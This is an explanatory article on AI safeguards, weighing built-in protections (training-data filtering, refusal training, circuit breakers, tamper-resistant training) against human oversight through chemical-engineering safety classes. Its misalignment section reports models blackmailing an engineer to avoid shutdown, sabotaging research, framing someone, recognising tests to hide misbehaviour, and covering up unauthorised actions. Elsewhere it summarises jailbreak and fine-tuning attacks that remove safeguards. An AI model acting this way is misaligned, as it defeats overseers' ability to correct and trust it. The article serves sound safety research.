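# AI safeguards that work unattended and safeguards that need continuous oversight

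## What it means for a safeguard to work unattended

AI safeguards are measures that prevent an AI system from causing harm or make harm less likely. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and companies use software to screen conversations and staff to read logs and close accounts. Unattended protection is a safeguard that must work after release without any person watching or acting. Continuous oversight depends on people who keep watching a system in use and can intervene. How far to rely on each has become a practical question because anyone can now download some very capable models and run them where their developers can't monitor them. Chemical engineers have worked on a similar choice since the 1970s, and their vocabulary applies to AI fairly well, though not perfectly.

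### Four classes of protection

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, of the chemical company ICI, gave a lecture in England titled "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". He asked whether chemical plants needed their large stocks of flammable and toxic material. According to CEP (2012), the magazine of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, he proposed removing hazards where feasible before turning to safety systems and procedures to manage them. Engineers came to call this inherently safer design. A hazard, in their sense, is a property of a material or of the conditions of its use, such as the toxicity of chlorine or the energy stored in compressed air. Removing a hazard therefore requires changing the material or the conditions.

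*Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2004) follows a 1996 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety in sorting the ways to deal with a hazard into four classes. A lawnmower illustrates all four.

- **Inherent** protection eliminates the hazard, or shrinks it until the consequences are tolerable. A string trimmer cuts grass without any blade. (Sheep or goats, Hendershot adds, might do the job too.)
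- **Passive** protection leaves the hazard in place and contains it with something that has no sensor and no moving parts. The deck over a mower's blade keeps hands and feet out simply by being there.
- **Active** protection detects an unsafe condition and puts the machine into a safe state. A "dead man" switch disengages the blade when the operator lets go of the handle.
- **Procedural** protection depends on people following rules, such as wearing steel-toed shoes and safety glasses to mow the lawn.

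Hendershot ranks them in that order for reliability and robustness, "usually (but not always)". According to MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on system safety, passive safeguards rank above active ones because they depend on physical principles, while active ones need a less reliable mechanism to detect and correct the danger. But passive protection restricts the designer more and is not always feasible, according to the same notes.

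The order has important exceptions, because a change that removes one hazard can introduce another. Replacing a flammable solvent with supercritical carbon dioxide removes the fire risk, but the new process runs at high temperature and high pressure. Chemical Processing's *Use Elegant Design to Bolster Inherent Safety* describes a less obvious case involving corrosion. Stainless steel seems to offer better built-in protection than carbon steel in some processes because it corrodes more slowly, but exposure to chlorides can crack it, and the damage is hard to detect before the part fails catastrophically. Carbon steel with a strong programme of inspection and replacement may then be the safer choice, because people can see it wearing out.

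Hardly any plant relies on a single class of safeguard. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), a study of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, arranges protections in much the same sequence, from eliminating hazards down to procedures and emergency response. It also warns about counting layers, because barriers that share a sensor, a power supply or a maintenance procedure can all fail from one cause.

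### Where AI safeguards fit, and where they strain

The model behind a chatbot consists of weights, the numbers learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model and change it. Its capabilities can lead to harm through misuse, when a person uses the AI system to do harm, or through misalignment, when the system pursues something its developers and users did not intend.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it, is the closest AI comes to inherent protection, and Kletz's slogan applies to it almost word for word. A trained refusal, a learned tendency to decline harmful requests, resembles passive protection. It is a built-in safeguard, meaning that it is part of the model's weights and goes wherever they go. An automatic safeguard is software run by the model's host that detects and blocks without waiting for a person. Like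 a sprinkler, it is active protection. Human review is procedural protection. Reviewers usually rely on a monitor, a program or person that reviews what an AI system does and raises alarms. Some monitors read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before it answers or acts. A system's monitorability is how well those watching it can catch its undesired behaviour.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) instead groups safeguards by stage: methods for developing safer models, methods for monitoring and controlling them in use, and tools for tracing models and their output in the wider world. This suits a developer planning its work, but it puts content filters and human reviewers in the same group, which hides the difference between a safeguard that needs a person and one that does not.

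A model's refusal is hard to place in the engineering classes. A mower deck blocks a foot because of what the deck is made of, so it doesn't need to recognise the foot or be retrained. A refusal works only if the model first recognises a request as harmful, so it depends on detection, the same dependence that ranks active protection lower. Models also learn to refuse from examples, so they can fail on requests unlike those examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. Developers therefore have to keep patching new weaknesses as attackers find them.

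Chemical engineers can disagree about whether a reactor strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is inherently safe or only passively safe, but CEP treats the question as unimportant if the design is good. The label matters more for AI because calling a safeguard "built in" suggests that it is as reliable as a steel reactor, and a trained refusal is much less reliable than that.

Filtering training data fits the category of inherent safety better, but it is an imperfect fit for a different reason. CEP describes inherent safety as so fundamental to a design that nobody can defeat it without changing the process. Only the owner of a chemical plant can change its process, but anyone who holds an AI model's weights can change the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), which may supply the knowledge that filtering removed.

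In *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, Varshney (2016) took four general strategies from the safety literature (inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards) and looked for counterparts in models that help people decide on loans, diagnoses and prison sentences. Inherently safe design became a preference for models that people can interpret, and for dropping input variables with no causal link to the outcome. Safe fail became the "reject option", in which a model reports that it cannot give a reliable prediction and a person steps in. Varshney worried mainly about training data that did not match the world, and said little about opponents trying to defeat the safeguard. Varshney also counted openness as a procedural safeguard, since outsiders can audit open code and open data. Open weights offer a similar benefit, but they also let outsiders alter the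 model.

### Whether anyone is watching, and who holds the model

Whether a safeguard needs a person present to work is a separate question from whether the developer still holds the only copy of the model, though people often confuse the two. A hosted model, which users reach only through its operator's servers, can run all night behind automatic blocking with no one on shift. A hospital can download an open-weight model, one whose weights are available to anyone, and have a doctor approve every answer. The model is then under continuous oversight, but by the hospital rather than the developer.

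How quickly a system must act often determines whether a person can oversee it. In *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) observed that handing doubtful cases to a human suits applications with enough time for it. For decisions made in milliseconds, they considered only something like a dead man's switch feasible, which stops operations in a reasonable manner. Scale can also rule out human review, since no staff could approve every reply in a chat service with millions of users.

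Whether a model has an automatic safeguard can depend on who runs it. The Chinese company DeepSeek runs its model R1 as a hosted service and has also released the weights. In the hosted service, software automatically compares each user's query with a list of keywords and sends flagged conversations to another DeepSeek model, which judges them against written safety standards. The system can then retract the conversation. A downloaded copy of R1 does not come with this safeguard.

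*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) tested the model with and without its risk control system, the software surrounding it. The test had 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English, covering 28 kinds of unsafe content, and a version of GPT-4o judged the answers. The model gave unsafe answers 25.2% of the time on its own and 8.5% of the time with the risk control system. The system achieved this partly by refusing more often, with the share of outright rejections rising from 5.6% to 27.3%.

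These results are for a 2025 model on a broad test that covers prejudice and family ethics as well as crime, so they don't directly measure catastrophic risk. The bare model was also tested with its refusals intact. And the two stages of DeepSeek's system are not independent barriers in the engineering sense, because the reviewing model sees only what the keyword list has flagged. Still, the same weights were much safer on the company's servers because of safeguards that are not included in the download. *DeepSeek-R1* can only recommend that other companies offering the model install something similar.

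| Safeguard | Engineering class | On the developer's servers | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous data left out of training | Nearest to inherent | Works | Works until someone supplies the missing knowledge |
| Trained refusal | Nearest to passive | Works, with gaps | Works, with gaps, until someone removes it |
| Automatic blocking | Active | Works while the host runs it | Absent unless the new holder installs it |
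| Human review | Procedural | Works while staff keep watching | Absent unless the new holder provides it |

The two upper rows depend on nobody interfering. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal activity so that a safeguard stops working. Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with a copy of the model needs to remove a built-in safeguard. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses "tampering" similarly. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the word for a different problem, secret interference during a system's development.

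A developer that gives up sole possession of a model loses the chance to correct mistakes. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. After OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has had more than three million downloads a month from a single site, and OpenAI has no reliable way to withdraw those copies.

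The same loss shows up in a newer style of safety engineering. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which analysts have only recently begun to apply to the most advanced AI. The method treats safety as a loop in which a controller acts on a process, receives feedback, and acts again. One requirement in the analysis is that the system must detect when a model's abilities outgrow its safeguards, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. The operator of a hosted model can meet this requirement. Once someone downloads a copy, the developer gets no feedback from it and has no way to control it, so only the new holder could do so.

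Developers can offer a model through their own services first and release its weights later. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced in October 2026 that the company's new model was available on its own services immediately and that the full weights would follow by 4 November. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot had already removed data related to cyberattacks from the model's training. That part of the protection would remain after the weights were released.

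A hosted model may not stay hosted, because its weights could be stolen. Thieves would then have the same control over it as someone who downloads an open model, and the host could no longer monitor its use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed public case of such theft as of December 2025, but judged that current security may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers.

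### Silent failure

An unattended safeguard can fail silently, meaning that it stops working and nothing alerts anyone who could respond. Control Global's *Exploit inherent safety first* mentions a similar problem in offices, a thermostat whose wire someone has disconnected. People go on adjusting it, with no effect on the heating. A cold room reveals that failure, but there is no such sign when a safeguard against a rare event fails, because an ordinary day feels the same with or without it. The developer of an open-weight model is in a worse position still, because nothing notifies them when someone strips the refusals from a downloaded copy.

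Hendershot describes an example from a plant. Late one Friday night, workers moved chemical waste through a steam-heated pipe, left the pipe full, as they had done for more than twenty years, and shut the unit down for the weekend. The steam pressure regulator then failed. The pipe heated up, setting off a reaction that nobody had known about, and burst early on Saturday. The building was empty, so no one was hurt, but also no one was there to notice that the regulator had failed. The company replaced the regulator and improved its maintenance. It also fitted a relief valve downstream to limit the pressure if a regulator failed again, whether or not anyone was in the building.

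## The case for training protection into the model

Hendershot's relief valve protects its pipe even when nobody is in the building, and people who favour built-in safeguards want AI models to have something comparable. These safeguards are trained into the weights, so even a stolen copy has them. They also act at once, replacing the harmful answer with a refusal, whereas a reviewer who reads the log the next morning can only limit the damage.

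Built-in safeguards also take few resources to run, because the developer does the work once, during training. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) calls filters on a model's input and output "cumbersome, resource-intensive", and points out that a model with the paper's own built-in safeguard needs no extra computation in use. Built-in safeguards also work without anyone reading what users type, so a clinic or law firm that runs a model on its own machines to keep its records private can have trained refusals without giving up that privacy.

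The argument is strongest when the weights are public. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *SDD* that anyone with the weights can retrain the model on any data and towards any goal. Rules about how people may train it don't stop an attacker, so the defence has to be in the model before release. Laws and controls on dangerous materials still apply afterwards, but the developer has no other protection at the level of the model. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that developers also have a legal motive, because tort law obliges them to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. A company may be liable if anyone can easily adapt its model to do serious damage.

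All of this assumes that the safeguard works and stays in place, which depends a great deal on how the developer builds it.

### Refusal training

A language model first learns to predict text, including much that its developer wouldn't want it to repeat. Refusal training comes afterwards. The developer collects requests, some of them harmful, and has the model write several answers to each. People, or another model following written rules, then pick the best answer, which for a harmful request is one that declines.

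In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developer uses people's choices between pairs of answers to train a second model that scores answers, then adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimization, skips the scoring model and trains directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With enough examples, the model also declines many harmful requests that were not in its training.

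The reward depends only on the answer, so the model keeps the knowledge behind the answers it has learned not to give. A request in an unfamiliar form may still bring it out. Zou and colleagues measured how often this happens in two small open-weight models, using HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. When asked plainly, Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with 12.4% of the requests and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 with 57.8%. Averaged over the plain requests and nine kinds of attack, the figures were 38.1% and 76.7%. Both models are old, so the increase under attack matters more than the exact numbers.

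One remedy is adversarial training, which adds known attacks to the training examples. Zou and colleagues tested a Mistral model that had been trained to resist one automated attack. That attack succeeded only 7.8% of the time, but an attack the training had not covered succeeded 68.7% of the time.

### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues propose an alternative that acts on the model's internal states as it writes. At each word, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, where related content tends to produce arrows pointing in similar directions. Many different tricks can get a model to write something harmful, but the internal states that produce the harmful text should be much the same whichever trick is used, so a defence that disrupts those states wouldn't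 need to anticipate the trick.

Training uses two sets of text. The "circuit breaker set" contains harmful answers. The "retain set" contains ordinary conversations, plus examples of proper refusals if the model already refuses well. Two copies of the model read both sets. One is the original, which stays frozen, and the other has a small number of added weights that training can change. On harmful text, training penalises the new copy for as long as its arrows point in a similar direction to the original's. On ordinary text, it penalises any distance between them. Training tries to make this total as small as possible:

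$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(r_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_s),\, r_{\mathrm{cb}}(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\lVert r_{\mathrm{orig}}(x_r) - r_{\mathrm{cb}}(x_r)\rVert_2$$

Here $x_s$ is a harmful text and $x_r$ an ordinary one, while $r_{\mathrm{orig}}$ and $r_{\mathrm{cb}}$ are the representations in the original model and the new copy. The cosine is 1 when two representations point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so training stops pushing the representations apart once they reach a right angle. The double bars denote the distance between two representations. The numbers $c_s$ and $c_r$ set the balance between redirecting the representations of harmful text and preserving those of ordinary text. Nearly all the weight is on redirecting at the start, and the two are weighted equally by the end.

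The later layers can do little with a representation at right angles to the one they normally receive, so an attempt at a harmful answer ends in a refusal or nonsense. Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful representations towards a single random direction, but that training did not converge.

On the HarmBench tests, average compliance with harmful requests fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral, while scores on general benchmarks dropped by less than 1%. The method also helped with agents, which are models that act through software tools. Given 100 requests for harmful actions such as fraud and harassment, the protected Llama model complied over 80% less often, even when the test forced it to begin using a tool.

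The training raised the Llama model's rate of needless refusals on a sample of everyday chats from 2.2% to 6.2%. Training on examples of cybercrime alone protected less well against other kinds of harm than training on a broader category of illegal activity. The tests covered only single exchanges, not long conversations in which a user might gradually work up to a harmful request.

Zou and colleagues also used the same texts to train a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and stops the answer when it detects harm. Across five test conditions, the better version let through 6.8% of harmful requests on Llama, compared with 3.1% for circuit breaking. On Mistral the figures were 14.3% and 11.2%. The test somewhat favored the classifier, because the attackers didn't know about it. Even so, a company that hosts its own model could get much of the benefit from a separate program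 that it can update at any time. Circuit breaking has a clearer advantage for downloaded models, because the people who download them get the protection without installing anything else.

Zou and colleagues overstate what their method does when they say it removes "intrinsic model hazards". Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, soon reported a 100% success rate for a modified attack, although the attack requires access to the model's internals. Fine-tuning is a more practical worry for open weights. When Tamirisa and colleagues tested a circuit-breaker version of Llama after five kinds of tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary refusal-trained Llama. The ability to produce harmful text was evidently still in the weights, and circuit breaking made it no harder to recover.

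### Training against tampering

Tamirisa and colleagues tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. In their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the developer repeatedly attacks the model during training and adjusts its weights so that the attacks achieve less.

Training protection into a model is meant only to make the protection expensive to remove. The method is designed for an attacker who has all the weights but a limited budget. It doesn't cover attackers who could afford a large part of the cost of training a model from scratch, since they could build an unprotected model anyway.

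The procedure goes as follows.

1. Put an ordinary safeguard into the model. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa's team scrambled the model's representations of hazardous text. For refusals, they started from Llama's existing refusal training.
2. Simulate an attack by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for 64 steps, each step being one small update to the weights.
3. Measure at several points along the way how far the attack has got.
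4. Go back to the weights from before the attack and change them so that a similar attack would get less far, while preserving the model's ordinary ability.
5. Repeat with other simulated attacks. The team ran 750 rounds for dangerous knowledge and 100 for refusals.

In mathematical form, the developer solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\; \lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{attack}\sim \mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}(\mathrm{attack}(\theta);\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}})\big] \;+\; \lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}\; \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}})$$

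- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, and $\min_\theta$ means finding the weights that make the whole expression as small as possible.
- $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$ is what the weights become after a simulated attack. $\mathcal{A}_{\mathrm{train}}$ is the collection of attacks that the developer draws from, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over them.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, a number that is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is the harmful material on which the developer checks this.
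- $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is the retain loss, which is low when the model is still good at ordinary text, and $\mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is a set of such text.
- $\lambda_{\mathrm{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\mathrm{retain}}$ set how much each of the two losses counts. For biosecurity the values were 4 and 1.

The retain loss itself has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta;\, \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D}_{\mathrm{retain}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

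For an ordinary text $x$, $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the next word. The term with the double bars penalises the squared distance between the model's internal representation of the text, $h_\theta(x)$, and its representation after step 1, $h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)$. Circuit breaking protects ordinary ability in much the same way.

TAR differs from most safety training because it applies the tamper-resistance loss to $\mathrm{attack}(\theta)$, the model as it would be after tampering, instead of to $\theta$. Calculating exactly how a change in the starting weights would alter the result of a long attack takes too much computation for a model with billions of weights. TAR therefore approximates by treating the change the attack makes as a fixed amount added to the starting weights.

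The choice of tamper-resistance loss was crucial. Tamirisa's team got better results by maximising the model's entropy than by maximising the attacker's error in predicting hazardous text. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its predictions over all possible next words. At maximum entropy the model guesses at random, and training could eventually keep it there for the whole simulated attack. When the team maximised error instead, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps of an attack, but the error was low again at later steps. For refusals they used the loss from direct preference optimization, which measures whether the attacked model is still more likely to give a refusal than a harmful answer.

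Tamirisa and colleagues tested how well dangerous knowledge was protected using 3,668 multiple-choice questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. The questions cover expert knowledge closely related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, but don't ask for the hazardous details. Random guessing would get 25% right. The team ran 26 fine-tuning attacks against the biosecurity version and 24 each against the chemical and cyber versions, most of them 500 steps long. All results are for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The last two columns show accuracy on general-knowledge questions.

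| Field | Unprotected model | Best earlier method, after attacks | TAR, before attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, unprotected | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 61.3% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 44.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 41.3% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

This is a big improvement on the earlier methods, which lost most of their effect under attack. But the average biosecurity score is a poor guide to how well the model is protected, because results varied widely between attacks and a determined attacker needs only one that works. After 18 of the 26 attacks, the model scored 30% or less, close to guessing. After six it scored above 50%, and the most successful attack brought it to 68%, almost the level of the unprotected model.

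The results also depended heavily on which attacks the developer had simulated. One type of attack broke early versions of TAR, so the team added it to the training. Average biosecurity accuracy after attacks then fell from 44.9% to 35.2%, and accuracy after the added type of attack fell by nearly 30 points. The team takes this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses one at a time. It also means that weaknesses the developer hasn't thought of may remain in the copies people download.

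TAR did much less for refusals. After five kinds of tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training. The model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. That is a large loss of quality for a model that still complies with most harmful requests after tampering.

Scores on general knowledge fell by an average of 10.6 percentage points across the three fields. That figure understates the loss, because guessing alone earns 25% on these questions. The biosecurity version lost about 30% of the unprotected model's score above that baseline. Few companies would accept such a loss in a model that has to compete with unprotected rivals.

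People mostly want open weights so that they can adapt a model to their own needs, and TAR allows this. Fine-tuning the biosecurity version on economics texts raised its accuracy in economics from 59.7% to 64.7%, but its accuracy on the hazardous questions only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, when TAR resists an attack, the model's ordinary ability also collapses. A well-meaning user whose data happens to contain some hazardous biology could therefore break the model without knowing why.

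The published claims are more modest than those in the 2024 preprint of the same title, in which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues reported resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. Outside researchers then found weaknesses, which the team traced to two mistakes. The data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained hazardous material, and a software bug made the test attacks present their data in orders the model had already seen in training. In the 2025 version, the team reports consistent protection for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000. They also state that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and recommend it only as a supplement to other measures.

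Chen and colleagues take a different approach to the same threat. They argue that a model doesn't have to refuse harmful requests as long as it never answers them, and that a model too damaged to answer anything would meet this standard. So they train it to respond to harmful requests with excellent but irrelevant answers, such as instructions for making coffee. An attacker who fine-tunes the model towards harmful answers also pushes it away from these good ones, which lowers its general ability. They report that the method works against malicious fine-tuning and that harmless fine-tuning leaves the model's ability intact. But the attacker still has the original file and can start again after a failed attempt. The same is true of TAR, so protection under either method should be measured by how many attempts and how much skill a successful attack takes.

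### Training against the model's own misbehaviour

Misalignment is a different problem for built-in protection. Often nobody is trying to remove the safeguard, but it has to hold in situations the developer never thought to include in training.

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a study in which AI models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and for training that would fix it. They concluded that the main cause was a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations, whereas the dilemmas had the model acting by itself with software tools. They suggest that in this unfamiliar setting the model reverted to patterns from its initial training, including science fiction about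 AI. As evidence, they found that Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

Researchers first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the test scenarios, in which the AI had a chance to do something unethical and didn't take it. This lowered the average rate of misbehaviour across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime only from 22% to 15%. When they changed the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on nearly three times as much of this data, some 85 million tokens (words or pieces of words), brought it to about 1%.

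Training on 3 million tokens of quite different data worked just as well. In these examples a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule for a good purpose, and asks the AI for advice. The AI faces no dilemma itself and takes no action. Claude wrote the answers and then revised them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the revision, misbehaviour was much more common, at 19%.

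Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. A large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't about blackmail and many described nothing more dramatic than a difficult conversation. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning. More varied training also helped. Adding descriptions of software tools to existing exercises made behaviour on the dilemmas improve faster, although the tools were of no use in those exercises.

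A model trained on the advice also did better on a broader automated audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test improved test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it removes the warning sign but leaves most of the misbehaviour. Anthropic trained one generation of released models partly this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

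According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers partly suppressed the internal activity associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. A developer who relied on the original score could have released the model believing that training had eliminated the misaligned behaviour.

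Removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data doesn't reliably help either. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, tried this at Google DeepMind with several unwanted traits, including blackmail in the same fictional scenario. Having a different model answer certain small sets of prompts got rid of the blackmail, but deleting those prompts and their answers did not. They still don't know which features of the remaining data pass the behaviour on.

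Lindsey, who belongs to the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic about training than Kutasov's team. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

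Lindsey's complaint that training often doesn't generalise well is a general judgement without a measured rate, but it fits much of what Kutasov and colleagues found. Their most direct remedy generalised badly, and they found the better ones after a long search through many kinds of data. Their results do show that training can generalise well, though they ran most of their experiments on older and smaller Claude models and acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations nobody has tried.

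*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) offers some evidence that training can correct a wider range of problems. In it, AI agents searched for training methods to correct ten known faults, including deception and a tendency to flatter users. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used in their search, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours. But all ten faults already had public tests, so the agents knew what to look for and could tell when they had succeeded. The case for relying on training alone is weaker for faults that nobody has yet thought to test for.

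## The case for leaving dangerous knowledge out

Refusal training, circuit breaking and TAR all start with a model that has already been trained on the dangerous material. Refusal training leaves that knowledge in the weights, so anyone who removes the refusal can access it.

The alternative is to remove the dangerous material from the training data before training begins, which is the closest AI comes to inherent protection. No one can trick a model into revealing something it never learned, and fine-tuning would have to teach it the subject from scratch, which should take much more data than changing how it behaves.

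The argument works only if the filter catches nearly everything that teaches the subject and the model cannot infer the missing part from the rest of its training data. How well these conditions hold depends heavily on the subject.

### Training a model that never read the material

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to keep a language model from learning biology relevant to weapons.

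Their filter has two stages. First, the team used an existing language model to compile key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject, and a simple program searched the training data for those terms. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of them and passed without further checks. The rest went to a classifier, a small language model trained on 198,184 labelled documents to separate hazardous biology from ordinary biology and everything else. Because the classifier read less than a tenth of the documents, it needed only about 0.83% of the computing used to train the main model.

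The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Every model processed 550 billion tokens, 500 billion in the main phase and 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist text. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the strict version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document that the keyword list flagged, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main phase and 9.36% in the final one. The milder version used the same rule in the main phase, but in the final phase the team kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless, so the filter removed only 4.96%.

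The classifier affected at most the last eleventh of training in the two filtered models behind the main results. *Deep Ignorance* therefore mostly demonstrates the effect of a blunt keyword list, which also removed a lot of harmless science. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, and they expect better classifiers to keep more of the harmless material.

### Measuring what a model doesn't know

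Testing for real weapons knowledge would mean writing down dangerous details, so the team measured proxy knowledge with the biology questions from the benchmark that Tamirisa's team used for TAR. One question is which viral vector (a virus that carries genes into cells) works in both dividing and non-dividing cells. The answer is harmless and has many uses in medicine. A model that lacks such facts probably lacks the hazardous ones too, but knowing them doesn't necessarily make a model dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues point out that causing real harm may take other abilities, such as interpreting images and using software tools.

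Multiple-choice tests can also make a filter look weaker than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. A model that has learned shortcuts like this one can score well without knowing any virology, so a filtered model may seem more knowledgeable than it is.

The researchers used two versions of the test to keep the model from working out answers by comparing the options. For one, they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the other, which had 1,076 questions, they presented each option separately and measured the probability the model assigned to it.

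The filtered models scored no better than chance on the second version. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less knowledge than the unfiltered model, but filtering worked somewhat less well than circuit breaking. Tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension showed no apparent loss of ability outside biology.

### Resistance to further training

The clearest advantage appeared when the team tried to put the knowledge back. They fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of the relevant scientific text, over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards the team added after training. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of the comparison because they considered it too resource-intensive and delicate.

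Resistance here means that the models relearned the subject slowly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same 10,000 steps as the upper end of what it takes to restore the lost performance. O'Brien and colleagues say that this is not a very large amount, since someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think the harder part would be collecting good material to train on. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that the computing costs under $100, so for a determined attacker much of the protection comes from the scarcity of the missing text. That protection is therefore weak for material that is plentiful in public databases.

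Filtering also protects against accidents. When the team fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while filtering remained effective. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents could unintentionally undo circuit breaking, but it is unlikely to teach a filtered model virology in the process.

Besides filtering out hazardous documents, the team tried teaching the models false biology. Another language model rewrote the hazardous documents with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and the team mixed the rewritten versions into the final phase of training. This didn't help, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even wrong biology made them familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

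### Information supplied from outside

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using dangerous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, while models with circuit breaking still did badly. The two safeguards therefore complement each other, and combining them also resisted several other attacks better than either did alone. But none of the defences withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied text.

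This matters more as models come with search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search engine can find the information, a person could have found it without the model. That is a fair answer when the danger lies in a single fact, but a weaker one when it lies in understanding and combining many technical papers, which is the sort of help a novice would want. Their test can't settle the point, because they asked for questions that a non-expert could easily answer with the abstract at hand. It shows that a filtered model can look up an answer, but provides little evidence about whether the model could reason through a subject it wasn't trained on.

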